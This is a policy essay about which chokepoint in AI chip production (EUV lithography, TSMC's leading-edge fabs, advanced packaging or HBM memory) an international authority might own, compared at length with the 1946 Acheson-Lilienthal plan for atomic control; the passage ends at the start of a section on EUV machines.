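# Which stage of the AI chip supply chain an international authority should own

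## How AI chips are made and what owning one stage would mean

An AI chip is a processor for training or running large AI models. It is a package containing one or more logic dies, which are the pieces of silicon that do the computing, and, beside them, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold data and feed it to the logic. Several companies are involved in making the leading chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all their logic dies. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the memory, and TSMC then joins the parts.

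With so few firms at each step, control of one step might amount to control of the whole supply. An American plan of 1946 proposed similar control over nuclear weapons, with an international authority owning uranium mines and the plants that make bomb material. If a similar authority could own only one stage of AI chip production, the candidates would be the lithography machines, the leading-edge fabs (factories that make logic dies with the most advanced processes, currently 5 nanometres and below), the advanced packaging plants and the HBM factories. Each is a chokepoint, meaning a stage that nearly all production must pass through and that few firms or places can perform. They differ a good deal in what an owner could do with them and in what it would take to transfer them to the authority.

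### From lithography machine to finished chip

The chain begins with lithography, the printing of circuit patterns. In EUV lithography, a machine bounces extreme ultraviolet light off a mask that carries the pattern and onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The fab then etches the pattern into the wafer, adds new material and repeats the cycle for each layer. ASML is the sole supplier of EUV machines, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV's Future Looks Even Brighter*. It shipped only 48 of them in 2025, along with 131 advanced DUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*. DUV lithography is the older method, which uses deep ultraviolet light and can print fine patterns only by repeated exposures. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reported that ASML planned about 65 standard EUV machines for 2026.

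Logic and memory makers both buy from ASML. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* puts the company's 2025 system sales at €16.1 billion to logic makers and €8.4 billion to memory makers. By the first quarter of 2026, memory makers accounted for half of system revenue, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. The owner of this stage would therefore supply the makers of both main parts of an AI chip.

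In the next stage, a leading-edge fab turns blank 12-inch wafers into logic dies over several months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's capacity for this. Its only leading-edge competitors are Samsung and Intel. One wafer holds dozens of AI dies, of which typically 50 to 85 percent work, and larger dies fail more often, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines could process 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, which was still too few to meet orders.

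Memory makers produce the HBM in their own factories. They make dies of ordinary working memory (DRAM), stack them eight or twelve high and wire them together vertically. Each bit of HBM takes up about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of commodity memory, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The ranking of the makers is not stable, so an authority that bought the market leader in early 2026 might by now own the second-largest maker. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 and Micron 18, according to figures from the market researcher Counterpoint reported in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박 2026). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64 percent and Samsung 15. The brokerage Bernstein estimates from Korean export statistics that Samsung went ahead in the third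 quarter, with $8.7 billion in HBM revenue against SK Hynix's $7.6 billion, as reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권 2026).

Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and HBM stacks. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. Its plants set the dies and stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. A failure here is expensive because both the logic and the memory in a bad package are scrapped. After testing, the finished chip goes onto a board and into a server. Nvidia designs most AI chips, with AMD, Google and Amazon well behind. These designers buy the physical parts from the firms above, so they have no chip factories for an authority to take over.

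*Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 paper on supply-chain chokepoints, uses the Herfindahl–Hirschman index to measure how concentrated the stages are. The index sums the squares of each firm's percentage market share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. EUV lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 (TSMC's 90 percent share, squared) and HBM 4,174, or about 3,900 using Counterpoint's newer shares. For logic, the paper gives only a regional figure, 92 percent in Taiwan, from work published in 2021. The index is a fair guide to how many owners an authority would have to buy out, but it doesn't measure what a stage's products are used for.

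### How much of each stage goes into AI chips

The stages differ in how much of their output goes to the largest AI chip designers. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the four largest (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of both HBM and CoWoS capacity in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic wafers.

Companies do not publish these shares, so Epoch AI built them up from a demand side and a supply side. On the demand side it infers how many chips each designer sold by dividing chip revenue by an estimated average price, and adds the chips and parts in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories. It then converts chips into components. For logic the conversion is:

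logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that work)

Epoch uses a similar formula for packaging wafers. It counts HBM in dollars, multiplying gigabytes per chip by price per gigabyte, with an allowance for memory lost in failed packages.

Epoch estimates supply differently for each component. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer and scales the result up to the world. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers. At about $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, and since TSMC has about 90 percent of capacity, the world total is about 445,000. For HBM, Epoch relies on Micron's statements about the size of the market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. For CoWoS, it draws a straight line between analysts' year-end capacity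 figures.

Because supply was growing fast, Epoch also accounts for the delays between production stages. A finished chip contains a logic die from roughly 16 weeks before shipping and went into packaging, along with its memory, roughly 8 weeks before shipping. Epoch therefore compares the chips of 2025 with logic wafers from about September 2024 to August 2025, and with packaging and memory from about November 2024 to November 2025. Almost every input is uncertain, so Epoch gives each a range with a most likely value, draws one value for each at random, computes the shares, and repeats. The published figure is the median of the results, with an interval that covers 90 percent of them.

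A later version of the work, the AI Chip Components explorer, counts by calendar quarter and gives somewhat lower shares:

| Component | Supply for 2025 chips, first estimate | Four designers' share, first estimate | Share in calendar 2025, explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | about 12% | about 10% |
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000–625,000 wafers | over 90% | about 87% |
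| HBM | about $31.6 billion | over 90% | about 90% |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) states that the four designers take roughly 80 to 85 percent of CoWoS supply. This is lower than the original estimate of "over 90" percent partly because it covers only the months after a shortage eased. The explorer's quarterly estimates are 98 percent at the end of 2024, 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025, and then 83, 86 and 84 percent as TSMC added capacity. The high first quarter raises the full-year 2025 figure to 87 percent. The original estimate also includes late 2024, when the shortage was at its worst, and divides by a smaller supply of about 600,000 wafers, compared with the roughly 640,000 that the explorer implies for calendar year 2025. Changes in how Epoch handles unsold inventory explain some of the remaining difference, though it is hard to say how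 much.

The drop in logic from 12 to 10 percent probably has a similar cause. The explorer's method uses a lag of 10 weeks, while the first estimate used 16 (Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives 12), and the shorter lag gives a later window, which contains more wafers. None of this changes the main result, because errors of the likely size cannot close a gap between a tenth and nine tenths. Epoch's counts of 3-nanometre wafers are 4 to 13 percent higher than those of SemiAnalysis, and its figure for Nvidia's share of HBM is 69 percent, compared with 68 percent from the market researcher TrendForce.

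Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* warns that the remainder includes idle capacity, modelling error and purchases by designers outside the count, among them Meta, Microsoft and Huawei, so it does not measure non-AI use. At the end of 2024 the remainder was more than a third of HBM, and a good part of that was Chinese companies stockpiling memory ahead of American export controls. AI's true share of HBM and CoWoS is therefore probably higher than the table suggests. For logic, the remainder is mostly phones and computers. Apple alone likely used more 3-nanometre-class wafers than the four counted designers combined.

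That will not last, because Nvidia's 2025 chips used a process from the 5-nanometre family, but its next generation, Rubin, moves to 3 nanometres. Google's, Amazon's and AMD's chips are converging on the same process. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. TSMC lacks cleanroom space for more machines, so the extra wafers for AI customers come largely from phone makers' share.

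These percentages are not directly comparable with Epoch's series, because they include the server processors and networking chips used alongside AI chips and cover only 3-nanometre wafers, which were about two fifths of the 3-to-5-nanometre total at the end of 2025. Some phone makers are also moving to 2 nanometres, where they will still be large customers. The forecast dates from March 2026, and by October there were reports of delays to Rubin. The shift from phone chips to AI is still hardly in doubt. An authority that took over the leading-edge fabs in 2025 would have been running mainly a phone-chip business, with AI as a smaller part, but by 2027 that will no longer be true of the 3-nanometre lines.

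### What an owner can do that a regulator cannot

Governments already control parts of this chain without owning any of it. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to designated countries, and there are also restrictions on ASML's EUV machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such measures, describes export controls as the hardware control furthest along in practice. It cites a judgement that they have been "mostly successful", though some chips get around them through third countries. Export controls affect where goods go but don't limit total production or domestic sales.

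Licensing goes further by attaching conditions to a transaction that a firm wants to make. For example, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, recent American policy on exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China requires evidence that the sales will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers. The regulator can refuse a license or impose terms, but only after a firm applies.

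Inspectors can find out whether a firm is keeping to a rule, but somebody else has to act if they find a breach. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests on-site inspections of fabs to check, for example, that they make no more than a set number of chips or that they make only authorised designs. The number of sites is manageable, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts fewer than 20 fabs that are needed for AI chip production.

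Under all of these arrangements, the firm still decides what to build and still has reasons to want to sell more. TSMC, for example, plans 13 new advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six plants abroad. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, told analysts in October 2026 that the company had no intention of leaving business to others. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) gives a Chinese account of the call. An owner could cancel expansion plans like these, run a line at half speed, turn a customer away or let capacity age, without having to prove that anyone had broken a rule.

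That requires control over operations as well as legal title. On the same call, an analyst asked Wei whether TSMC would own and operate the factories of Terafab, a chip plant project of Elon Musk's companies, which were discussing cooperation with TSMC. Wei answered that various arrangements were possible but that TSMC must operate the factories. He evidently cares more about who runs a plant than about who holds the title, and an authority should too. Here, owning a stage means holding the property and having the power to set its output, choose its customers and direct its staff.

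### Tests of control

Five questions bring out how much an owner would get from each stage.

1. How much of the world's AI chip output passes through it? Nearly every leading AI chip needs a logic die, HBM and advanced packaging, so as kinds of work these stages score about the same. The sharper question is how much passes through the plants that the authority would actually acquire. One purchase covers EUV machines. For HBM, buying SK Hynix alone would leave half the market outside.

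2. How much else passes through it? Epoch's shares answer this for 2025. Where most of a stage's output goes into phones and computers, the authority inherits customers it has no interest in controlling, and every one of them has a reason to oppose the transfer. A cut in total output there may also miss its target, if AI firms outbid the rest for what remains.

3. Does the owner get volume control or order control? Volume control is the power to limit how much a stage produces in total, without choosing which products. Order control is the power to accept or refuse a particular product or customer. A seller of lithography machines has the power to limit volume, since fewer machines eventually mean fewer wafers, but a machine in a customer's fab will print a phone processor or an AI chip with equal ease. A fab that works to customers' designs knows each product before the first wafer starts.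 Chiam and colleagues describe TSMC as a kingmaker that in 2026 favours AI customers over consumer electronics when it shares out scarce wafers. That is order control already at work, for commercial ends, and an authority could turn it round.

4. How soon does a closure bite? Epoch's lags give a first approximation. If packaging stopped today, sales of finished chips would feel it in about 8 weeks; for logic wafers the delay is 10 to 16 weeks. Stocks stretch this out. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, $8.8 billion of it in finished goods. A halt to lithography sales works on another scale altogether, because the installed base, the machines already delivered and running in factories, would carry on printing.

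5. How long does a bypass take? A bypass is a way to make useful AI chips without the stage that the authority owns. It might be a rival that exists today, an inferior method that somebody improves or a copy of the stage that somebody builds from nothing. Packaging has rivals already. Nvidia has sent H200 chips to the American firm Amkor for packaging, and Amazon and Google are taking up an alternative from Intel. Secret construction looks much harder for fabs: *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how states could verify AI agreements, holds that covert fabs cannot at present produce frontier AI chips, because the plants are too large and complex to build unseen. Open construction is another matter. China has a domestic chain that already produces some notable AI chips, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty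 with commentary, concedes.

The value of a monopoly depends on how quickly closing the stage takes effect and how long others need to bypass it. If the closure takes three years to take effect and a bypass takes two, closing the stage achieves little, even if the authority started with a complete monopoly. Slow but complete control might still suit an authority that wants to limit growth over a decade, but one that has to stop production in an emergency needs a stage near the end of the chain.

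### What would have to change hands

A stage that scores well on control may be nearly impossible to transfer. Sites are the easiest part to picture transferring, because an authority can take possession of a list of buildings, though TSMC is building so fast that the list would need constant revision. The machines come with the buildings, but they need their maker's engineers, spare parts and software to keep running, so a fab would lose value over time if the authority that owned it fell out with ASML. ASML earned €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales, from servicing and upgrading machines its customers already had.

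Staff knowledge is harder to transfer by contract. Much of it concerns yield, the share of output that works, and people learn it on the production line. According to Epoch AI, the version of CoWoS that Nvidia's Blackwell chips require started at lower yields than the older version, and a mask change had fixed the problem by late 2024. Samsung had to raise the yield of a new memory process before it could ship its current generation of HBM. An authority could inherit the staff with this knowledge if they agreed to stay.

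An authority that bought one company in the supply chain would not own that company's suppliers. ASML has 5,100 of them, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. If the authority bought ASML, it would take over the contracts with these firms and depend on them from the first day, and the suppliers' home governments could interrupt deliveries to it.

No seller can transfer legal jurisdiction over a plant. Every plant stands on some state's territory, where that state's courts decide who owns it and its police decide who can enter. The authority would therefore need lasting consent from the Netherlands for ASML, from Taiwan for most of the leading-edge fabs, and from South Korea and the United States for the HBM makers. The draft superintelligence treaty raises a similar danger, that a country might join, build up a chip supply chain as a member, and then withdraw. If a country that hosted the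 authority's plants withdrew, the authority would still hold the deeds, but the country would control the plants. That would be worse than losing a stock of finished chips, because the plants could keep producing more for many years.

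## Uranium mines and production plants in the 1946 atomic plan

At the start of 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. The United Nations had just set up a commission on the control of atomic energy, and the American government needed a position to take to it. A committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, asked a Board of Consultants for a technical plan. David Lilienthal, who chaired the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, led the board. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the plan's main author. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, published that March, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and the plants that turn uranium into bomb material.

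The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published in March 1946, proposed that an international authority own uranium mines and run the most dangerous plants. By December, the UN commission had dropped ownership of the mines but kept international management of those plants. An authority over chips would face the same decision about which parts of a long production chain it needs to own.

### Why uranium looked controllable

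Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, so a state without it could not make a bomb, however much money and talent it had. The consultants wrote that protecting the world against the misuse of atomic energy would be vastly more difficult if that energy could come from a common material such as clay or iron. They explained that nuclear reactions release energy on a large scale only when the lightest nuclei join or the heaviest split. Nuclei join in the sun at many millions of degrees, and the consultants saw no prospect of reproducing this on earth in the foreseeable future. Splitting, or fission, is useful only if it keeps itself going through a chain reaction, in which neutrons from one split nucleus split others.

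Thorium, a metal slightly more abundant than uranium, cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, but a state that started with a fair amount of uranium could use it to turn thorium into an explosive. Thorium would not need controls if the controls on uranium were perfect. The consultants did not expect them to be, so they included thorium in case some uranium escaped control.

Control also required uranium to be scarce enough to monitor. The consultants knew that small amounts occur almost everywhere, and they expected prospectors to find new sources. But the experts apparently believed that high concentrations form only under very special geological conditions, according to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, so an international body would have to survey and control a fairly limited set of areas. Uranium had few commercial uses in 1946, so control would disturb few existing customers. The consultants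 asked only that the arrangement hold for "the next decade or two", and thought that adding another material later would be easier than setting up the original system.

Nuclear physics establishes that a bomb needs uranium, but the claim that rich ore is rare could be overturned by further exploration because it was based only on where people had looked.

### The stages that the atomic authority would have owned

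According to the consultants, anyone who wants a bomb has to solve three problems: getting raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and making a weapon from the result. Uranium-235 is the rare form of uranium that splits readily, and plutonium is a metal that reactors make from the common form. The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved any one of the three problems, or could do so after small alterations. Mining and the production plants therefore both counted as dangerous, even though neither is useful to a bomb maker without the other.

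*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* lists four activities as too dangerous to leave to nations:

- prospecting for uranium, mining it and refining it, and to a lesser extent the same for thorium;
- enriching uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, by any known method;
- running reactors that make plutonium and the plants that extract it;
- research and development in atomic explosives.

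The atomic authority itself would have owned the mines or controlled them through leases, run the refineries, held the stockpiles, and built and operated the reactors and separation plants, including the wartime American ones at Hanford and Oak Ridge. It would also have kept ownership of the bomb material, even when it leased some out as reactor fuel.

The plan is therefore a poor precedent for controlling a technology through one well-chosen stage. A chip authority that owned only lithography, or only packaging, would own much less of its chain than the consultants thought necessary for atomic energy. The consultants did write that production plants could be regarded as the most dangerous stage, because they produce material fit for explosives. The plan included the mines partly as a second barrier. A state that wanted a secret bomb would have to evade the controls on ore and then build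 large plants unseen. The consultants thought the whole effort would be too large to hide, even if camouflage or a remote site might conceal one part of it.

The consultants also tried to keep the monopoly small. They thought a complete monopoly would be "hard to live under" and might in time lose the public support that security depended on. So they left radioactive tracers, small research reactors and a large part of power generation to nations and private firms. This depended on denaturing, which meant contaminating uranium-235 or plutonium so that it would still run a reactor but would not readily make a bomb. The consultants estimated that a state that diverted the denatured fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons from it. The atomic authority's own plants would still have produced about half of all atomic power, because only they could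 make the fuel for the safer plants run by nations and firms.

The division between what the atomic authority had to own and what it could leave alone rested partly on a forecast that denaturing would work, and that forecast failed. Wu (1972) pointed out in *The Baruch Plan*, a history for a committee of the US House of Representatives, that nobody had demonstrated denaturing in practice 25 years after the plan.

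### Ownership instead of inspection

The consultants thought inspectors could not enforce a simpler arrangement, in which nations would mine uranium and build reactors themselves but promise not to make bombs. Wu sets out their reasons. Peaceful and military production share most of their steps, so inspectors would have to watch every stage from the ore onwards and judge what the operators meant to do with the product. That would take a great many inspectors, and the consultants expected Americans to find them as obnoxious as anyone else would. Able scientists would not want a police job, and those who took it would do no research of their own and fall behind the people they were inspecting. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to start secret work of its own.

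*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that it is far easier to discover an operation that should not exist than to find out whether a lawful one is being run unlawfully. If any nation may mine uranium for peaceful use, an inspector who finds a mine has to follow the ore to see where it goes. If only the atomic authority may mine, a mine opened by anybody else is itself a violation. The report calls this a "red light", and nobody would have to wait for evidence that the ore was going to a bomb. The same reasoning applies to reactors. Anyone else who built one would be breaking the rule, whatever its stated purpose, and a government that interfered with one of the international plants would give an equally clear warning.

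This danger-signal argument is the best part of the plan, and the signal comes from the ban on everyone else. If a treaty closed every uranium mine in the world, a new mine would be just as suspicious, even with no international owner. But the consultants wanted atomic power and research to continue, which required uranium mining. If nations mined under licence, lawful and unlawful mines would look alike. International ownership would let one body do all the mining, so the work could continue while the ban on everyone else remained total.

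The argument also depends on three assumptions. The first is that the atomic authority can find other people's mines, which for uranium mostly meant having good geologists and the right to send them anywhere. The second is that the states that matter have accepted the ban, since a mine in a country that never signed breaks no rule. The third is that somebody will act on the signal. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, gave this last point much more weight than the consultants had. In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech of 14 June 1946, he demanded swift punishment for violators, with no veto for the great powers to protect themselves. He said a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized an international plant on its soil might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Ownership therefore shortens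 the warning time if a host government seizes the authority's plants, because they make useful material whoever controls them.

The consultants saw two more advantages in owning and operating. First, an operator can design for control from the beginning. The atomic authority might leave a deposit alone because it would be hard to audit, or choose one enrichment method over another because diversion would be easier to spot. Second, an operator stays informed. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that a body with only police functions would soon know too little to recognise a new danger, so the consultants gave the authority a large research programme, including sole charge of research on explosives. With all this in place, they expected that only raw materials would need large-scale inspection.

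### How ownership of the mines dropped out

Two members of Acheson's committee, James Conant and General Leslie Groves, worried from the start that the consultants had played down inspection too much. Lilienthal made some changes, but the report remained negative about inspection. The people around Baruch, President Truman's appointee to represent the United States in the UN commission, later attacked international ownership of the mines.

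Fred Searls, the mining engineer on Baruch's team, did not believe that one body could manage all the sources of uranium. Representatives of mining interests sought Baruch out and told him the same. One executive predicted that an international administration would upset wages, cause dissatisfaction and have tremendous difficulty managing workers of different nationalities. John Hancock, another member of the team, objected on principle that international ownership would violate the rights of private enterprise. His practical objection was harder to answer, because uranium is often mined together with other minerals. The wartime American project, for example, got most of its domestic uranium from the waste of vanadium mills. Hancock argued that a country would never accept international ownership of such a mine if it contributed a lot to the country's economy. The consultants had seen that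 their atomic authority would have vanadium and radium to sell, but they had treated this as ordinary trade.

At one meeting Hancock said he preferred more inspection and less ownership. Acheson replied that the Russians would not accept inspection as the main safeguard. Hancock disagreed, and by Wu's account they never settled it. Acheson had the stronger argument about Soviet consent, because inspection by foreigners was at least as hard to sell in Moscow as foreign ownership. But Hancock and the mining firms were concerned with what American and allied owners would accept, and the plan needed the agreement of both the Soviet Union and those owners.

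Baruch's team looked for something in between. One version left the mines in national ownership under "reasonable regulations". Another relied on strict inspection and accounting where mines separated out their uranium. When Baruch met Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups, he told them that he preferred to license private mines, and he suggested the word "dominion" for the relation between the atomic authority and the raw material. The word was usefully vague. In his speech he proposed to bring uranium and thorium under the authority's dominion, with the exact form of control depending on the geology, mining, refining and economics of each deposit. He was much more definite about production plants, where the authority was to have "complete managerial control" and own what the plants made. A later American memorandum left mining in national hands but called for complete ownership of all uranium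 and thorium from the moment the ore came out of the ground.

Baruch still described tight control of raw materials as "a keystone of the plan", and he repeated the danger-signal argument almost in the consultants' words. That argument no longer fitted very well, because once private firms may mine under licence, a mine is not suspicious in itself. Part of the signal survives, since inspectors can check the mines they find against a register and treat any unlicensed one as suspicious. At the licensed mines, however, they must again weigh ore and ask where it went.

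The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946), dated 31 December, completed the change. Owning mines and ore still in the ground, the commission found, was "not to be regarded as mandatory". It had gone through the chain stage by stage, asking in each case whether inspectors could account for the material:

| Stage | What the commission thought sufficient |
|---|---|
| Mines and mills | Inspection with guards, unrestricted access, and independent weighing and analysis |
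| Refineries | The same, with the right to shut the plant down, clean it out and count |
| Enrichment plants | Management by the international agency |
| Plants extracting plutonium, except at small research reactors | Management by the international agency |
| Reactors | Licensing, inspection or management, depending on size and design |

Inspectors could not rely on accounting at an enrichment plant, because in 1946 nobody could measure the uranium-235 entering and leaving it accurately enough to compare the amounts. The agency would therefore have to appoint the plant's manager, who would answer to it. The commissioners said the danger of the operation would require the agency to manage it even if measurements became much better. They also thought it almost impossible to detect secret bomb manufacture itself, so control had to prevent anyone from accumulating the material.

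The commission's rule was to inspect the stages where counting works and take over management of those where it does not. The rule is sensible, but it may not settle which stages should have an international owner, because mining, the stage that was dropped, also had private owners and a lobby. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that states controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades. The American government could therefore offer Oak Ridge and Hanford without asking shareholders. It is hard to say how much metallurgy and the mining companies each contributed to the decision to drop mining. Every candidate stage in the chip chain belongs to private firms, so an authority over any of them should expect the kind of opposition that the mines provoked.

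In its second report, of September 1947, the commission specified that the agency would hold its property as a trustee for all the signatory states, and that the treaty would closely control its right to dispose of it. The treaty would also set how plants and stockpiles were distributed among countries, because the commissioners thought that decision too important for world security to leave to the agency. An owner can normally close a plant or refuse a customer at will, but the states of 1947 were unwilling to give an international body that much discretion. A chip authority might likewise own a stage of the supply chain under a treaty that fixes that stage's output.

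The Soviet Union rejected international ownership altogether. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, called the idea "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let the agency interfere in states' internal affairs. The talks continued until November 1949, after the Soviet Union had exploded its own bomb.

### How much uranium anyone could control

While diplomats discussed an international monopoly, the United States and Britain were trying to build their own. They had created the Combined Development Trust in June 1944, with Groves as its chairman, to supply the bomb project with ore and gain control of as much of the world's uranium and thorium as possible. Groves told a committee that the Trust's policy was to seek exclusive control of all deposits, according to minutes published by the US State Department. The Trust bought about 1,560 tonnes of uranium oxide ore from the Belgian Congo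 in 1944 alone, and Groves paid $37.5 million into its special account before he left in 1947, according to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*.

The Trust's investigations give the best contemporary test of the consultants' geological premise. Groves reported the results in a secret letter of 3 December 1945, a few weeks before the Board of Consultants began its work:

| Uranium | Share under the Trust's group of nations | Where the rest was |
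|---|---|---|
| Current output | 97% | Not given |
| Large, lower-grade deposits ready for early commercial development | 60%, in South Africa | Sweden |
| Large, low-grade deposits that countries might work in ten years or more, regardless of cost | 35%, in the United States and India | Russia and Argentina |

The 97 percent figure describes the market supplied by mines working in 1945, most of them in countries friendly to Britain and America. The 35 percent figure describes what governments could do if they ignored price, as a government that wants a bomb probably would. Groves thought Russia's resources were far inferior and probably unavailable "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". He thought further discoveries were quite possible in China, Manchuria and Portuguese West Africa. He also saw no possibility of complete commercial and political control of the world's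 uranium and thorium, and he warned that all his figures were rough.

These numbers measure what two governments could obtain by purchase and influence, so they do not refute the consultants' plan. An international body that Russia and Argentina had joined would have started with their ore too. But the numbers do show that no organization could control the ore supply without those countries. Even a purchaser that bought 97 percent of output would still be far from controlling the supply.

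Groves was largely right about Soviet uranium ore. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor 2021) describes how the Soviet supply came from a few poor deposits in Central Asia. Ore from the first mine there, at Tiuia-Muiun in what is now Kyrgyzstan, contained between 0.14 and 4.52 percent uranium oxide, while the Congo's Shinkolobwe mine typically yielded 65 percent uranium. At the end of 1940 Soviet scientists had 1.5 tons of uranium. Stalin's government ordered a large search in 1943 and 1944, which found nothing new. The secret police then took over the mines and used prisoners to work them, but in the spring of 1945 they counted only 430 tons of available ore. If that ore was no better than Tiuia-Muiun's best, it held about 20 tons of oxide. Groves assumed that an atomic energy project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium.

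The uranium shortage held up the Soviet bomb for the first few years after the war. Years of prospecting at home had found too little ore, but the Soviet Union then fuelled its bomb project from substantial deposits in Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany, which its armies had occupied. The Trust had never controlled these deposits, and Groves's letter does not mention either place.

In the years after the negotiations, prospectors found uranium in places where nobody had expected it in 1946. Wu considers these discoveries more important, in hindsight, than the experts' dispute over whether the mines could be managed. Summerscales writes that by the 1950s uranium had proved so much more abundant than expected that controlling the mines was no longer workable. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, mainly regulates and oversees. Unlike the atomic authority proposed in 1946,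 it does not own the world's nuclear materials.

If an atomic authority had already existed, it might have coped with the new uranium finds for a while. It would have owned each one, and a mine under any other owner would still have been a violation. But it would have had more ground to survey and more governments to compensate, and more countries would have had ore worth leaving the treaty for. Uranium does not have to be rare for the danger-signal argument to hold, but the places where an unlawful mine could open must be few enough for one organisation to watch, and each discovery added more of them.

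### What carries over to chips

Chip makers start from silicon, one of the most common elements in the earth's crust and a main ingredient of sand and clay. The consultants chose clay as their example of a material that would make control vastly more difficult, and this is almost literally the case with chips. No authority could own the world's sand, so the chip supply chain has no equivalent of the uranium mine. Fabs, packaging plants and memory factories correspond to the production plants of 1946, which the consultants thought most dangerous and for which the UN commission still wanted international managers. Lithography machines have no counterpart on the consultants' list, and nobody proposed that the atomic authority should own the firms that equipped Oak Ridge.

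The part of the plan that failed on geological grounds therefore has little bearing on chips, but the contrast between 97 and 35 percent is relevant. Like Groves's 97 percent, TSMC's 90 percent of leading-edge capacity is a share of current production for customers who care about price. A chip authority would need the equivalent of the 35 percent, which is the share it would still control if a large state decided to make AI chips regardless of cost, with poor yields and older machines. Nobody seems to have published that figure for chips, and it is surely well below 90 percent.

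The danger-signal argument applies to chip fabs only if rival producers stop first. In 1946 the United States had the only production plants of any size, so a ban on all others would have closed almost nothing. If an authority took over TSMC's fabs today while Chinese fabs kept operating lawfully, it could not treat the next Chinese fab as a warning sign. If China joined the agreement, the argument would be strong again, because a leading-edge fab is very hard to hide and inspectors would not have to find out what the owner of an unauthorised fab intended to make.

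Even then, someone has to define what the ban covers, which is hard for chips because their factories have so many other customers. A rule that only the authority may run leading-edge fabs would put the phone industry under an international monopoly, the kind of total control that the consultants expected people to find unbearable. Hancock's objection about mines with other valuable products applies more strongly to fabs than it did to vanadium. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly say that the nuclear supply chain looks easier to control with little disruption to industry, while AI is already a major economic technology. That contrast is much weaker for HBM and advanced packaging, whose output goes mostly into AI chips, than for logic wafers.

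The commission's rule about counting favours inspection instead. An inspector can count wafers, dies and memory stacks, whereas engineers have to sample and measure the continuous flow of isotopes in an enrichment plant. But many dies fail, which complicates the count. If a fab reports that 60 percent of its AI dies work when 70 percent do, it can sell a seventh of its working dies elsewhere, and inspectors will discover this only if they test the scrap or understand the process well enough to doubt the reported yield. This gap in the accounting is smaller than the one at Oak Ridge, and testing could close most of it, but inspectors of chip plants would need the expertise that the consultants thought only an operator could keep.

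The comparison between uranium and chips is weakest on the permanence of the bottleneck. No engineer could remove the need for uranium, yet the attempt to control it failed because people found more. The bottleneck in chips is machinery and skill, which people can copy. The consultants thought enrichment plants would probably always be as enormous and use as much power as those at Oak Ridge, but they added that this was "not a law of nature" and wanted their atomic authority to be the first to know if it changed. Groves was more confident that machinery would remain a barrier. In 1948 he wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union did not have enough precision industry, technical skill or scientists to come close to duplicating the Manhattan Project (quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust*, 2014). The Soviet Union tested its first bomb a year later. Spies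 had helped, though historians disagree about how much, and it also helped to know that a bomb could be built. Anyone who now wants to copy an EUV machine or a leading-edge fab likewise knows that it can be done.

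## Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines

DUV lithography uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, far wider than the finest lines on a leading-edge logic die. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so a machine can print those lines in a single exposure. But almost every material absorbs EUV light, including air and the glass in lenses, so an EUV machine has to work in a vacuum, steer its light with mirrors and make far more light than reaches the wafer. An authority that bought ASML, the only company that sells EUV machines, would own the whole stage but have much less power over the machines ASML had already delivered.

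### From tin droplet to printed wafer

An EUV machine prints one layer of a chip in five steps.

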